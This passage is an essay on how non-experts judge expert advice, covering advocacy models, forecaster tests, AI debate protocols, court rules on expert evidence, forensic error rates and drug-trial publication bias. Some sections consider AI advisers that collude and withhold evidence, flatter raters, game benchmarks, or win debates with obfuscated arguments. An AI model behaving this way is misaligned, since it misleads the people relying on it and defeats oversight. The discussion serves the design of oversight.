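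In 1999, Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole gave a different reason for opposition, which is that it motivates people to look for evidence. In their model, a client can pay investigators only according to the final decision. An investigator asked to search both sides of a question may find strong evidence for each. Because the two cancel out, the client leaves things as they are, just as if the investigator had found nothing. Paying for that outcome would therefore also reward an investigator who hadn't searched. With two advocates, the client can pay each one when the decision goes their way, so both have a reason to search. But advocates will hide evidence that hurts their own side, although, as Migrow and colleagues note, Dewatripont and Tirole assume that they cannot forge it. Hiding evidence misleads the client if the opponent fails to find it.

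Two AI advisers may lack the opposed interests that these arguments depend on, even if a user tells them to take opposite sides. Two copies of one model could share an aim as well as blind spots, and evidence that both withhold or overlook will not come up in the discussion.

### Advisers who want to look able

Some advisers do not care what the client decides but want the client to think well of them. *Independent versus Collective Expertise* (Catonini, Kurbatov and Stepanov, 2023) reports that earlier work by Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen showed that such advisers may go along with whatever the client already believes. Say a client thinks a project is 80% likely to succeed. She asks an expert whose private evidence is right 90% of the time if he is good and 50% if he is bad. Nobody knows which he is, and both are equally likely, so on average his evidence is right 70% of the time.

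His evidence points to failure. By Bayes' theorem, the chance of success falls from 80% to about 63%, so he still thinks success is more likely. The client will judge him once the outcome is known. If she takes reports at face value, a correct one raises her estimate of the chance that he is good from 50% to 64%, while a wrong one lowers it to 17%. He can expect her estimate to average about 34% if he reports failure and 47% if he reports success, so he reports success. The client foresees this and learns nothing from him, although an honest report would have told her whether the chance of success was 63% or 90%. In this model, the expert can be truthful only if the client's initial confidence in success is no higher than the average accuracy of his evidence.

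Letting experts talk to each other before they report can help. If two experts both have evidence of failure, the chance of success drops to about 42%, and together they will say so. But if their evidence conflicts, they go back to agreeing with the client and hide their disagreement. Catonini and colleagues conclude that a panel of two is more informative than separate reports when the client starts out confident, but less informative when she is unsure. They cite the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger as a case where a joint recommendation hid the fact that some experts thought the shuttle was not ready.

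Training can put a similar pressure on an AI system. If human raters score answers they cannot check, answers that match their beliefs will probably score well. The pressure may be stronger than in the reputational model, where the client learns the truth before judging the adviser. A user can reduce it by asking in a fresh session without revealing an opinion, but this does not correct for beliefs the raters shared.

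### Can a test expose an ignorant forecaster?

Judging advisers by their track records seems to avoid most of these problems, since outcomes do not depend on anyone's motives, but it requires a standard for what counts as a good record. A natural test is calibration, which requires, for example, that it rained on about 70% of the days when a forecaster gave a 70% chance of rain. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that someone who knows nothing about the weather can pass this test in the long run, whatever the weather does, by choosing forecasts partly at random in response to the record so far.

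In 2003, Alvaro Sandroni extended the result to any test that reaches a verdict after a fixed number of outcomes and has at least a 95% chance of passing a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, whatever they are. For each such test, a forecaster who knows nothing about the probabilities can use a random method of forecasting that also has at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever the outcomes turn out to be.

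The proof treats the test as a game between nature, which picks the outcomes, and an impostor, who wins by passing. If nature had to reveal its probabilities before the game, the impostor could announce them and pass 95% of the time, like a true expert. The minimax theorem states that, in a finite game like this where both players may randomise, neither gains by learning the other's random strategy in advance. The impostor must therefore have a random strategy that passes just as often without knowing nature's probabilities.

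The result covers only tests that a true expert is almost sure to pass in any possible world. This excludes a test that demands 90% correct predictions, because even a perfect expert would fail it if the events were coin tosses. An institution that needs advice only on fairly predictable matters can accept the risk of rejecting a true expert and use such a test anyway. Fooling a test may also take an unrealistic amount of computation. Vohra and Lance Fortnow later constructed a test that an impostor can reliably pass only by solving very hard computational problems.

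Comparing rival forecasters is another way to tell an expert from an impostor, as Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, and separately Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart, showed in 2008. One method is to multiply together the probabilities each forecaster gave to what happened. If an expert says 90% for each of ten events while an impostor says 50%, and nine of them happen, the expert's product is about 40 times as large as the impostor's. When one of the two knows the true probabilities, the chance that the other's product is ever 20 times as large is at most one in 20. An impostor can match an expert by copying, so the rivals should submit their forecasts simultaneously. The comparison also cannot show that either forecaster is an expert, since both may be impostors.

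These proofs assume an impostor who knows the test. A human witness can rarely practise for such a test, but an AI developer can train a system on a public benchmark thousands of times. Comparing rival systems is also less useful if they learned from the same data and give nearly the same forecasts.

### Questioning a more powerful machine

Computer scientists make harsher assumptions than the economists. In their models, the adviser, called the prover, may say anything, and the client, called the verifier, has little computing power. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in the 1980s to study what the verifier can still learn by asking questions.

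A colour-blind person can use the idea to check a friend's claim that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. She hides them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether she did. The friend will always know if the colours differ. Otherwise he can only guess, and his chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. Twenty correct answers in a row therefore give her excellent evidence that the colours differ, without her having to assume he is honest.

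An interactive proof must let an honest prover convince the verifier of a true claim and leave any dishonest prover only a small chance of convincing her of a false one. Adi Shamir, building on others' work, showed in 1990 that such proofs exist for every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving it would take astronomically long. The verifier turns the claim into one about a huge sum. She has the prover describe parts of the sum as polynomials and checks them at random points. Two different polynomials agree at only a few points, so if the prover lies about one polynomial, he will almost certainly have to lie about the next, until he makes a false claim simple enough for her to check.

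The algebra works only for questions that someone can state as exact computations, which rules out questions such as whether a drug causes autism. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 partly to handle questions that depend on human judgement. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge decides who won. The judge does not have to find the flaw in an argument because the opposing system looks for it.

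Suppose an AI system claims that a calculation of about a million steps ends in a particular result:

1. The system states what the calculation had produced at the halfway point.
2. Its opponent picks the half that it says contains an error.
3. The system states the result halfway through that half, and the opponent picks again.
4. After 20 rounds, a single step remains, and the judge checks it.

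If the claim is false, at least one half contains an error, and an opponent who knows the right values can always point to it. If the claim is true, every step the opponent could choose is correct. The judge therefore reaches the right verdict by checking only one step in a million. Irving and colleagues proved that, if both debaters play perfectly, debate lets a judge with modest computing power settle the same class of problems that Shamir's result covers.

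### Obfuscated arguments

Perfect play requires debaters who can find any error. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described how debaters may fail to do so. A dishonest debater splits a false claim into a thousand smaller claims. One of them is wrong, but neither side can tell which. The opponent may know that the conclusion is false, but if she picks a claim at random, her chance of finding the error is one in a thousand.

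The product of two large prime numbers is an example. A computer can quickly establish that the product is not prime, yet finding its factors may be practically impossible. A dishonest debater could claim that the number is prime because it has no divisor in the first range of candidates, none in the second, and so on. The opponent knows that one of these statements is false but cannot say which. She could win here by showing the judge the quick test, but other cases may have no such shortcut.

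The judge cannot solve this with a simple rule. If he accepts every argument in which the opponent finds no specific error, obfuscated arguments will win. If he rejects long arguments whenever the opponent insists there is an error somewhere, honest debaters can no longer use them.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras replied in 2023 with doubly-efficient debate. The honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computation and can win even against an opponent with much more. But the honest debater must be able to break the whole argument into steps that a person could check. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) notes that this restricts the method to a smaller class of problems. The method would not help with a conclusion a model reached by an intuition it could not spell out.

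*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same three researchers, tries to relax this condition. One system, the prover, breaks the claim into parts. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each part is true instead of having to find the error. The prover can then challenge probabilities that it thinks are too high or too low. If one of a thousand parts is wrong and neither system knows which, the estimator can give each part a probability of 99.9%, and the prover has no reliable way to challenge these probabilities successfully. They are also consistent with the conclusion being false, because a 0.1% chance of error in each of a thousand parts adds up to one expected error.

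An honest prover therefore needs a stable argument, meaning one that small doubts of this kind do not overturn. An argument with several independent lines of support may be stable, but a chain of a thousand indispensable steps is not. If the prover finds a stable argument made of parts it can solve, it can beat any dishonest estimator. An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with comparable computing effort, even when the argument is unstable. Some true claims may have no stable argument that a prover could find efficiently, so the method may reject them. That seems the better error for an institution that fears false advice more than missed opportunities, but it is still a real drawback.

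All these forms of debate need a sound final check. In a mathematical dispute, a proof assistant could provide it mechanically. Elsewhere, a person or a weaker model has to judge the last small claim. Being right about most such claims may not be enough, because a dishonest debater who knows the judge's weaknesses can try to build an argument that ends on a claim the judge is likely to get wrong. Researchers have tested limited judges in debates between language models, with some encouraging results.

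## Court rules and trial records on expert evidence

A trial is an old form of debate in which the people deciding know less than the experts who testify. Courts add gatekeeping, in which the judge decides whether the jury may hear an expert at all. For a century, American judges have disagreed about how to make that decision. Because they publish their reasons, the record is unusually full, but readers can rarely tell from it whether the expert was right.

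### From general acceptance to reliable methods

The best-known early standard for admitting expert evidence comes from the D.C. Circuit's *Frye v. United States* (1923). A murder defendant wanted a scientist to tell the jury the result of a lie-detection test based on blood pressure, and his lawyers offered to have the scientist run a test in front of the jury. The trial judge refused both offers, and the appeals court agreed. It held that expert testimony must be based on something that has "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs", and that physiologists and psychologists had not yet accepted this test. A judge can apply *Frye* without knowing anything about blood pressure, by identifying the right field and finding out what its members think. Some states, including New York, still use a version of this standard.

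The Supreme Court replaced it for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Two children with serious birth defects had sued the maker of Bendectin, a morning-sickness drug that their mothers had taken. Their experts relied on animal studies and on unpublished reanalyses of earlier human data, and the lower courts rejected this work because other scientists did not generally accept it. The Supreme Court held that general acceptance was no longer the test. The judge must decide whether the testimony is relevant and has a reliable foundation, and may consider:

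- whether anyone can test the theory or technique, and whether anyone has
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication
- how often it produces errors, and whether standards govern its use
- whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts it.

Dillon's electrician with lung cancer is based on Robert Joiner, whose case the Supreme Court decided in *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997). His experts relied partly on studies in which infant mice developed cancer after massive injections of PCBs. They also cited four studies of people. The researchers in two of these had not suggested a link between PCBs and lung cancer, the third study did not mention PCBs, and the people in the fourth had also swallowed toxic rice oil. The trial judge excluded the experts' testimony. The Supreme Court upheld her decision, ruling that a judge may find "too great an analytical gap" between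 an expert's data and his opinion.

Justice Stevens disagreed with this part of the ruling. The experts had never claimed that any single study was enough. They had weighed all the studies together, as the US Environmental Protection Agency does when it assesses cancer risks, while the trial judge had examined them one at a time. Stevens thought the judge had evaluated the experts' conclusions, a task *Daubert* had left to the jury.

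The Court also ruled that appeals judges should overturn a trial judge's decision about an expert only for abuse of discretion. Stevens pointed out that the Court did not hold that letting Joiner's experts testify would have been wrong. Two federal judges can therefore reach opposite decisions about the same science, and an appeals court may have to uphold both.

The Supreme Court's *Kumho Tire Co., Ltd. v. Carmichael* (1999) extended gatekeeping to experts who are not scientists. A tyre had blown out on a minivan, killing a passenger. Dennis Carlson, an engineer who had worked at Michelin for ten years, blamed a defect because he found fewer than two of four signs of misuse. He claimed to judge small differences in tread wear by sight and touch, but could not say whether the tyre had travelled 10,000 miles or 50,000. He had first inspected the tyre itself on the morning of his deposition.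 The Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude his testimony, and held that experts must be as rigorous in court as they are in their ordinary work.

Rule 702, the federal rule on expert testimony, has required experts since 2000 to have enough data and to apply their methods reliably, but many judges left jurors to weigh failures on either point instead of ruling on them. In *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, Capra (2024), who was reporter to the committee that drafted the amendment, partly blames *Daubert*, which contains passages that suit both strict and lenient judges. Since December 2023, the rule has stated that the side offering an expert must show the judge that the testimony "more likely than not" meets each requirement. The expert's opinion must also stay within what the method supports.

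Some opponents complained that the amendment would end a presumption that expert testimony is reliable. Capra took this complaint as evidence that the change was needed, because the law contained no such presumption. In May 2026 the committee proposed adding the same standard of proof to the general rule on admissibility (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). It is still studying a separate rule for AI output.

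### Deferring to a field or examining its methods

A judge who defers to a field will go wrong when the whole field is wrong. In *Kumho*, the Supreme Court gave the example of astrology, whose general acceptance among practitioners does not show that it is reliable. The judge's conclusion also depends on whom the judge counts as part of the field. A judge who consults only hair examiners will probably hear that hair comparison works, while statisticians may ask what evidence supports it.

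A judge who examines the method herself may not understand it. Justice Breyer acknowledged in *Joiner* that judges are not scientists, but he thought they still had to do the task. *Kumho* was a fairly easy case, because it takes no knowledge of engineering to be suspicious of an expert who can interpret tiny differences in wear but cannot tell a lightly used tyre from a heavily used one. The disputes in *Joiner* and the acetaminophen litigation were about how to combine or interpret studies, which is a large part of what scientists are trained to do.

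The choice between the two tests may matter less in practice than these arguments suggest. Edward Cheng and Albert Yoon reasoned in 2005 that if defendants thought *Daubert* was stricter, they would move cases to federal court more often when sued in *Frye* states. They compared Connecticut, which adopted *Daubert*'s approach in 1997, with New York, which kept *Frye*, and found that the state's test had no significant effect on how often defendants moved their cases. One explanation is that *Daubert* made judges more careful whatever their state's official test.

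### What the forensic science reviews found

Forensic science is a hard test of gatekeeping because judges admitted many of its methods for decades before anyone measured how well they worked. *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*, a 2009 report by a committee of the US National Research Council, concluded that no forensic method except nuclear DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to consistently link evidence to one specific person or source.

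The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of leading scientists, then spent a year studying methods that compare features, such as fingerprints or the marks a gun leaves on ammunition. It reviewed more than 2,000 papers, according to the White House's *PCAST releases report forensic science criminal courts* (2016). The central requirement in PCAST's *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016) is what the panel called foundational validity. For a method that relies on an examiner's judgement, somebody must have measured how often examiners make mistakes on samples whose true source is known, and long experience or professional certificates cannot replace that measurement.

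DNA analysis of samples from one person, or of simple mixtures, met this standard. Fingerprint comparison also met it, but with a higher error rate than many jurors would expect. PCAST calculated that false matches could be as frequent as 1 in 306 based on one study and 1 in 18 based on another. Firearms comparison did not meet the standard because only one suitable study existed, and bitemark comparison fell far short. The Justice Department objected on the day of publication that the panel had ignored relevant research. When PCAST asked which studies it meant, the department eventually answered that it had none to add.

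NAAG, the association of state attorneys general, summarised the report as asking federal judges to refuse evidence from five disciplines, overruling precedent if necessary. Capra reports that most courts did not change their practice. He found that forensic experts had exaggerated in about 25% of the reported federal criminal cases he reviewed. In 2006, for example, an appeals court found no error in admitting testimony that footwear comparison had a zero error rate. Capra drafted a rule against overstatement, but the Justice Department, the largest user of forensic experts in federal court, opposed it, and the committee settled for the milder wording adopted in 2023.

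The FBI's review of its own hair testimony is the clearest evidence of what gatekeeping missed. Before about 2000, FBI examiners routinely compared hairs under a microscope and told jurors how similar they were. A microscope cannot show that a hair came from one particular person. The FBI, the Justice Department and two groups that work for defendants reread old transcripts to find statements that went beyond the science. Wisconsin Watch's *Hair analysis here's how the FBI got it wrong* (2017) describes the main kinds, including claims that a hair matched one individual and unfounded probabilities attached to a match.

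By March 2015, the reviewers had examined 268 trials in which an FBI examiner had testified against the defendant, and had found erroneous statements in 257 (96%), according to the *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis Review Project* page of NACDL, the national association of defence lawyers that took part in the review. At least 35 of the defendants received death sentences, and 33 of those cases contained errors. Of 28 examiners, 26 had made errors in testimony or laboratory reports, according to the joint announcement in the Innocence Project's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors in at least 90%* (2015). Because nearly all of them made the same kind of mistake, a second opinion from a colleague would have offered little protection.

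These figures do not mean that 96% of the defendants were innocent, or that 96% of the hairs came from somebody else. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *FBI admits to flawed forensic testimony* notes that there may have been other evidence of guilt. A smaller FBI study from 2002 better indicates how often the comparisons themselves were wrong. Of 80 pairs of hairs that examiners had associated with each other, DNA tests showed that 9, or 11%, came from different people. Hair comparison therefore had some value, but far less than jurors were told. At Santae Tribble's murder trial in Washington in 1980, the prosecutor suggested that there was perhaps one chance in ten million that a hair belonged to someone else. In 2012, DNA tests showed that none of the 13 hairs in the case was Tribble's and that one came from a dog.

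### How researchers measure a forensic error rate

*Daubert* invites judges to ask for an error rate, but the rate depends on how researchers count. The only firearms study that PCAST accepted was a 2014 black-box study from Ames Laboratory, a US government research centre in Iowa. In a black-box study, researchers look only at the examiners' answers, not at how the examiners reached them.

The researchers fired 25 new pistols of the same model and collected the cartridge cases. They sent 15 sets to each of 218 examiners. Each set contained three cartridge cases from a single gun and one of unstated origin, and the examiner had to say whether the same gun had fired all four, answering yes, no or inconclusive. The same gun had fired all four in five of each examiner's sets, but not in the other ten. The researchers knew the right answers because they had fired the guns themselves.

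Many earlier studies had been easier because they used a closed set, in which every unknown bullet came from one of the guns provided. An examiner could match the obvious ones and work out the rest by elimination. PCAST calculated a false-match rate of about 1 in 5,000 for these studies. In the Ames study, examiners made 22 false matches in 2,178 comparisons of cartridge cases from different guns. They correctly ruled out a match in 1,421 comparisons and called the other 735 inconclusive.

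| How one counts the inconclusive answers | Calculation | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As correct | 22 of 2,178 | 1.0% |
| Left out | 22 of 1,443 | 1.5% |
| As errors | 757 of 2,178 | 34.8% |

PCAST left them out. It also allowed for chance, and concluded that the true rate could be as high as 1 in 46.

Each way of counting inconclusive answers has some merit. Inconclusive is the right answer when the marks are too faint to interpret, and it accuses no one. But if inconclusive answers count as correct, an examiner who gave one every time would have a perfect score. Examiners can also be more cautious in a test than in a criminal investigation, when a detective is waiting. Leaving inconclusive answers out seems most sensible for a juror who has just heard an examiner declare a match, because it gives the error rate among firm answers. Even then, she should know how many hard comparisons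 the examiners left undecided.

In the Ames study, examiners answered "inconclusive" in 34% of comparisons between different guns but in only 1% of those involving the same gun. An inconclusive answer was thus about 33 times as likely if the guns were different, which makes it fairly strong evidence for the defendant, though jurors might assume it favours neither side. Laboratory policy may explain part of the gap, since some laboratories discourage examiners from ruling out a gun of the right make and model.

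Examiners were about 98 times as likely to declare a match when the gun was the same as when it was different. By Goldman's arithmetic, that makes a declared match powerful evidence, but not certainty. Suppose the odds were 1,000 to 1 against a particular gun before the comparison, because nothing else linked it to the crime. After a declared match, they would still be about 10 to 1 against.

An average error rate can also differ greatly from an individual examiner's. Five of the 218 examiners made 20 of the 22 false matches, so a defendant would want to know the record of the one testifying against him. The examiners had volunteered and knew they were being tested, both of which probably made the results look better than ordinary casework. A larger 2022 study by Keith Monson, Erich Smith and Eugene Peters found false-match rates below 1% when inconclusive answers counted as correct, but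 examiners called around two-thirds of the comparisons between bullets from different guns inconclusive.

### Cross-examination and the absent analyst

In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court expected cross-examination to deal with shaky but admissible evidence. Criminal defendants also have a constitutional right to cross-examination, which a judge's belief that the evidence is reliable cannot replace. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Court applied this right to laboratory work. Elizabeth Rast, an analyst at a state crime laboratory, had tested substances found with Jason Smith and identified them as drugs. She left the laboratory before his trial, so the prosecution called a colleague, Greggory Longoni, who read her notes and gave what he called an independent opinion.

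The Court held that Longoni's opinion supported the prosecution only if Rast's notes were true. The jury was therefore relying on Rast, whom Smith could not question. The justices returned the case to the Arizona courts, which still had to decide whether the notes were testimonial. That depends largely on whether their main purpose was use in a prosecution.

In an earlier case from Massachusetts, the Court said that a defence lawyer could ask an analyst which tests she ran and whether she had the skill to interpret the results. But in 2012 a Massachusetts chemist named Annie Dookhan admitted that she had identified some drugs by looking at them instead of testing them, and defence lawyers had questioned her in many trials without discovering this. Her employers became suspicious after she took samples from the evidence room without signing them out. An inspection of the laboratory's records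 could have caught her sooner. In 2017 the state's highest court dismissed more than 21,000 drug cases as a result of her misconduct.

Cross-examination seems to have done little in the hair cases either, since 257 juries heard the erroneous statements. A lawyer who does not know the limits of a method cannot ask about them. At the *Conference on Proposed Amendments* (2019), on Rule 702, the public defender Rick Williamson said that defence lawyers, including him, tended to assume that old rulings made forensic evidence admissible and to leave their objections for cross-examination. He said few of them checked why the older court had allowed it.

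### Rival experts and neutral ones

A defendant who can afford an expert may do better, but each side will choose one who helps its case. Capra quotes Judge Lewis Kaplan on a survey in which 84% of lawyers said an expert's adamant support for their position was important in choosing one. Nearly two-thirds of the experts thought their willingness to draw firm conclusions helped them get hired. Careful experts may therefore be underrepresented before the trial begins.

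Anthony Ray Hinton's case shows how badly the adversarial process can work when one side has little money. In 1986 an Alabama jury convicted him of two murders, mainly because the state's experts said that six bullets came from his mother's revolver. His lawyer wrongly believed that the court would pay no more than $1,000 for an expert, and hired a civil engineer with one eye who had trouble using the microscope. The engineer concluded that the bullets did not match the revolver, but the prosecutor easily ridiculed him. Three well-qualified examiners later said that they could not match the bullets to the revolver. The Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that the lawyer's mistake about funding made his performance constitutionally deficient, and Hinton left prison in 2015 after nearly 30 years.

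Judges can appoint a neutral expert instead. Justice Breyer recommended this in *Joiner*, citing an offer from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to have scientific organisations suggest names. Federal judges have long had this power under Rule 706, but only about a fifth of those who answered a 1993 Federal Judicial Center survey had ever used it. Those who had used it almost always reached a decision consistent with the expert's advice. That is reassuring if the expert is right, but whoever chooses the expert may in effect decide the case.

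Court-appointed experts worked well in the litigation over silicone breast implants. In 1996 Judge Sam Pointer appointed four scientists from different fields to examine claims that the implants caused diseases of the immune system and connective tissue. After two years they reported that the evidence did not support the claims, and a committee of the Institute of Medicine independently reached a similar conclusion in 1999. Thousands of claims depended on the answer, but few courts can spend two years on one scientific question.

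Australian courts and tribunals have developed concurrent evidence, which lawyers call hot-tubbing. The experts first meet without the lawyers and write a joint report listing what they agree on and where they differ. At the hearing they take the oath together, and the judge leads a discussion of each disputed point. The experts can comment on each other's answers and question each other directly. Then the lawyers ask their questions.

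This procedure gives a judge more of the evidence that Goldman thought a novice could use, because she can watch one expert answer another's objection immediately. An expert is also less likely to get away with a technical evasion in front of a colleague than in front of a lawyer. But a confident speaker may dominate, and two experts from the same mistaken school will agree in the joint report. Judges who have used the procedure mostly like it, though their approval does not show that they decide more cases correctly.

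### Does gatekeeping select for reliability?

The history of Bendectin is a good argument for gatekeeping. More than 30 published studies had examined women who took the drug, and none had found that it caused birth defects, but jurors who felt sorry for an injured child might easily have blamed it anyway. The maker had withdrawn it in 1983, largely because of the lawsuits, and the FDA approved the same combination of ingredients again in 2013. Justice Breyer addressed this kind of harm in *Joiner*, where he argued that gatekeeping should help lawsuits discourage dangerous products without destroying useful ones.

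If judges were filtering by reliability, one would expect them to be at least as strict about a weak method when a prosecutor offers it as when another party does. Peter Neufeld, a co-founder of the Innocence Project, reported in 2005 that federal appeals courts had published 67 decisions on challenges to prosecution experts in the first seven years after *Daubert*. The government won all but six. Criminal defendants who appealed the exclusion of their own experts lost 44 of 54 appeals. In civil cases, defendants who challenged plaintiffs' experts won about two-thirds of the time, according to the legal scholar Michael Risinger's survey of reported decisions.

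These numbers exaggerate the contrast somewhat. Appeals judges defer to trial judges, so whoever lost at trial will usually lose again, and defendants who won their challenges and were then acquitted had no reason to appeal. Prosecutors also offer a good deal of sound evidence, such as routine drug chemistry. But in 2002, Jennifer Groscup and colleagues examined 693 appellate opinions in criminal cases and found that the rate at which courts admitted expert evidence had not changed significantly after *Daubert*. In federal civil cases, however, Lloyd Dixon and Brian Gill of the RAND Corporation found that judges rejected more of the challenged evidence as unreliable in the years just after the decision.

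Critics conclude that courts screen expert evidence according to the litigants' resources. A drug company can pay several experts to examine a plaintiff's evidence and lawyers to write hundreds of pages about it, while a public defender may have neither an expert nor the time. The hair cases and the unequal success rates support this conclusion, although precedent and judges' trust in prosecutors probably also matter. A judge who hears no serious objection has little reason to investigate a method that other courts have accepted for decades, and Rule 702 does not require her to determine whether it is reliable when nobody objects.

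Judges can be strict with forensic evidence when someone explains its weaknesses to them. In *Abruquah v. State* (2023), a Maryland murder case, the defence called Faigman to explain the weaknesses of the firearms studies, including their treatment of inconclusive answers. The state's highest court ruled, four to three, that the examiner should not have told the jury without qualification that the bullets came from Abruquah's gun, and ordered a new trial.

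## Regulators that depend on industry's own studies

In court, each side has a reason to point out weaknesses in the other's evidence. A regulator deciding whether to approve a drug, a car or an aircraft usually deals with only one party, the company seeking approval, which also supplies most of the evidence.

Regulators depend on industry's own studies mainly because trials are expensive. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) puts the average late-stage clinical trial at $35 million and reports that industry pays for an estimated 70% of trials. The FDA recommends three to five trials for a new antidepressant. If a government funded them, taxpayers would pay for every drug that failed, and officials would have to choose which molecules to test. Since 1962, American law has instead required the manufacturer to prove that its drug works. This requirement gives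 companies a strong reason to look for favourable evidence but no reason to publicise other results.

Milgrom's salesman disclosed everything because his buyer could tell when he was hiding something. Drug regulators try to make sure they can tell when a company is hiding something, partly by finding out about trials before anyone knows the results.

### How drug regulators check a company's evidence

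Before a trial starts, the company sends the FDA a protocol that names the outcome on which the drug will succeed or fail. The company can't later hide the trial or replace the outcome with one that looks better. Public registries give outsiders some of the same protection. Leading medical journals began to require registration in 2005, and a 2007 US law made it compulsory for most drug trials. In *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, Decker and Ottaviani looked at trials that companies had not registered in advance and found that the number of results jumped at the threshold where they begin to look convincing. This suggests that some researchers had adjusted their analyses or left out disappointing results.

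Agencies can also ask for patient-level data, a separate record for each participant. A statistician can use these records to rerun the analysis and check, for instance, whether the result depends on how the company handled data from people who dropped out. The FDA normally gets such data. According to Rueckbeil's *Clinical trials raw data pilot* (2024), the European Medicines Agency can request them but does not receive them by default. Companies usually send it summaries, or lists of patients in PDF files, which are awkward to analyse. In 2022 the agency began a pilot in which companies could volunteer usable data. The FDA, by contrast, has experimented with reviewing some new uses of cancer drugs from summaries alone to save time. Citeline's *FDA Piloting Oncology Supplement Review Using Only Data Summaries* reported a concern that no regulator would then have the full data.

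The maker of the antidepressant paroxetine funded a trial of the drug in adolescents, and a 2001 paper on the trial described paroxetine as effective and generally well tolerated. Joanna Le Noury and colleagues obtained the underlying records and published their own analysis in 2015. They found that paroxetine had done no better than a placebo on any outcome specified in the protocol, and that more teenagers had harmed themselves or become suicidal on paroxetine than on the placebo. The original paper had listed some of these events as "emotional lability", and nobody could have corrected this misleading label from the summary tables because the tables used it too.

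Re-analysis is much less useful if somebody invented the data, so agencies also send inspectors to compare a company's records with the patients' own files. In 2002, FDA inspectors visited an Alabama doctor who had enrolled about 400 patients in a safety trial of the antibiotic Ketek, and found signs of fraud. She later went to prison. But when the FDA asked a panel of outside experts about Ketek in January 2003, it presented the trial without telling them what the inspectors had found, so the experts relied on the bad data.

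Finally, agencies limit how much they risk on a company's studies by approving drugs in stages. Companies test a drug on small groups before large ones, and the FDA may approve it provisionally on early signs of benefit if the company agrees to run another trial. In 2011 it approved Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, this way. The follow-up trial found in 2019 that the drug didn't work, but the FDA did not withdraw its approval until 2023, and provisional approval is a much weaker safeguard if reversing it takes four years.

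### Antidepressant trials in the FDA's files and in the journals

Companies must report all their relevant trials to the FDA to get a drug approved, so the agency's files include trials that never appear in medical journals. For *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner, a psychiatrist and former FDA reviewer, and his colleagues used these files to trace 74 trials of 12 antidepressants. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of these were published. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 were never published, and 11 were published in a form that the researchers thought made them look positive. In the journals, 94% of the trials appeared positive, compared with 51% in the FDA's files.

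Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the study with four newer drugs. They called a trial transparently published if its journal article matched the FDA's verdict. The effect sizes below are the drugs' average advantage over a placebo in standard deviations, a measure of how much patients' scores vary.

| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trials in the FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
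| Trials without a positive result that were transparently published | 4 of 37 (11%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Effect size in the FDA's files | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect size in the journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

In the follow-up, Turner and colleagues classified the older trials slightly differently, so they counted 37 without a positive result. Journals exaggerated the effect of the older drugs by about a third and that of the newer drugs by about a fifth. When the researchers included only doses that the FDA had clearly approved, the exaggeration for the newer drugs disappeared.

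They think the registration rules probably played a major part in this improvement, but note that lawsuits and bad publicity might have produced it anyway. The sample is also small, and all eight newer trials that were not transparently published tested only two drugs, so a few companies' decisions could explain much of the result. Enforcement had also been weak, with more than $5 billion in potential fines for unreported results left uncollected.

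One of the two drugs, vilazodone, had two positive trials and five negative ones. Journals published only the positive ones, which raised the drug's apparent effect size from 0.16 to 0.28. The FDA knew about all seven trials and still approved vilazodone in 2011, because it does not require every trial to succeed. Seeing all the evidence gave the agency a more accurate estimate of the drug's benefit, but it still had to decide how much benefit was enough.

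### Does the sponsor's money cause the difference?

These comparisons show that trials with disappointing results tended to go unpublished, but not why. Companies may have withheld the results, or journal editors may have rejected them. The comparisons also cannot show whether independent researchers would have done better, since they cover only trials that companies submitted for approval.

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by the medical-evidence organisation Cochrane, drew on 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Their conclusions also matched their own results less often. Yet they were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received the treatment. They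 also did about as well as the others on standard checklists of design flaws, so a regulator who looked only for those flaws would have missed the difference.

Cochrane concluded that industry sponsorship introduces a bias that the checklists do not capture. That may be right, but companies could also have sponsored the more promising drugs. The same innocent explanation might account for Goldman's figures on cancer research.

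Oostrom largely dealt with this problem by comparing trials of the same drugs with different sponsors. For example, Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, was the sole funder of 14 trials that compared it with Prozac, and Effexor came out ahead in 12. It came out ahead in only one of the three trials with other funding. Across a large set of antidepressant and antipsychotic trials, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its maker was involved in the trial than when it was tested against the same competitors without its maker's involvement.

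Most of this gap came from unpublished trials, which is why it shrank when Oostrom added them to the data. Differences in dose, trial length and patient characteristics did not explain it. The gap was also smaller after journals began requiring registration. Nobody assigned sponsors to trials at random, and a company might have improved its chances in ways the data don't record, but the results are still good evidence that sponsorship itself affects what doctors read.

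If most of the bias comes from unpublished trials, it should mislead doctors more than the FDA, which already sees those trials. Oostrom roughly estimates that properly discounting sponsored results would reduce approvals of psychiatric drugs by 10%, so that figure may be too high for the FDA.

### Industrial Bio-Test and good laboratory practice

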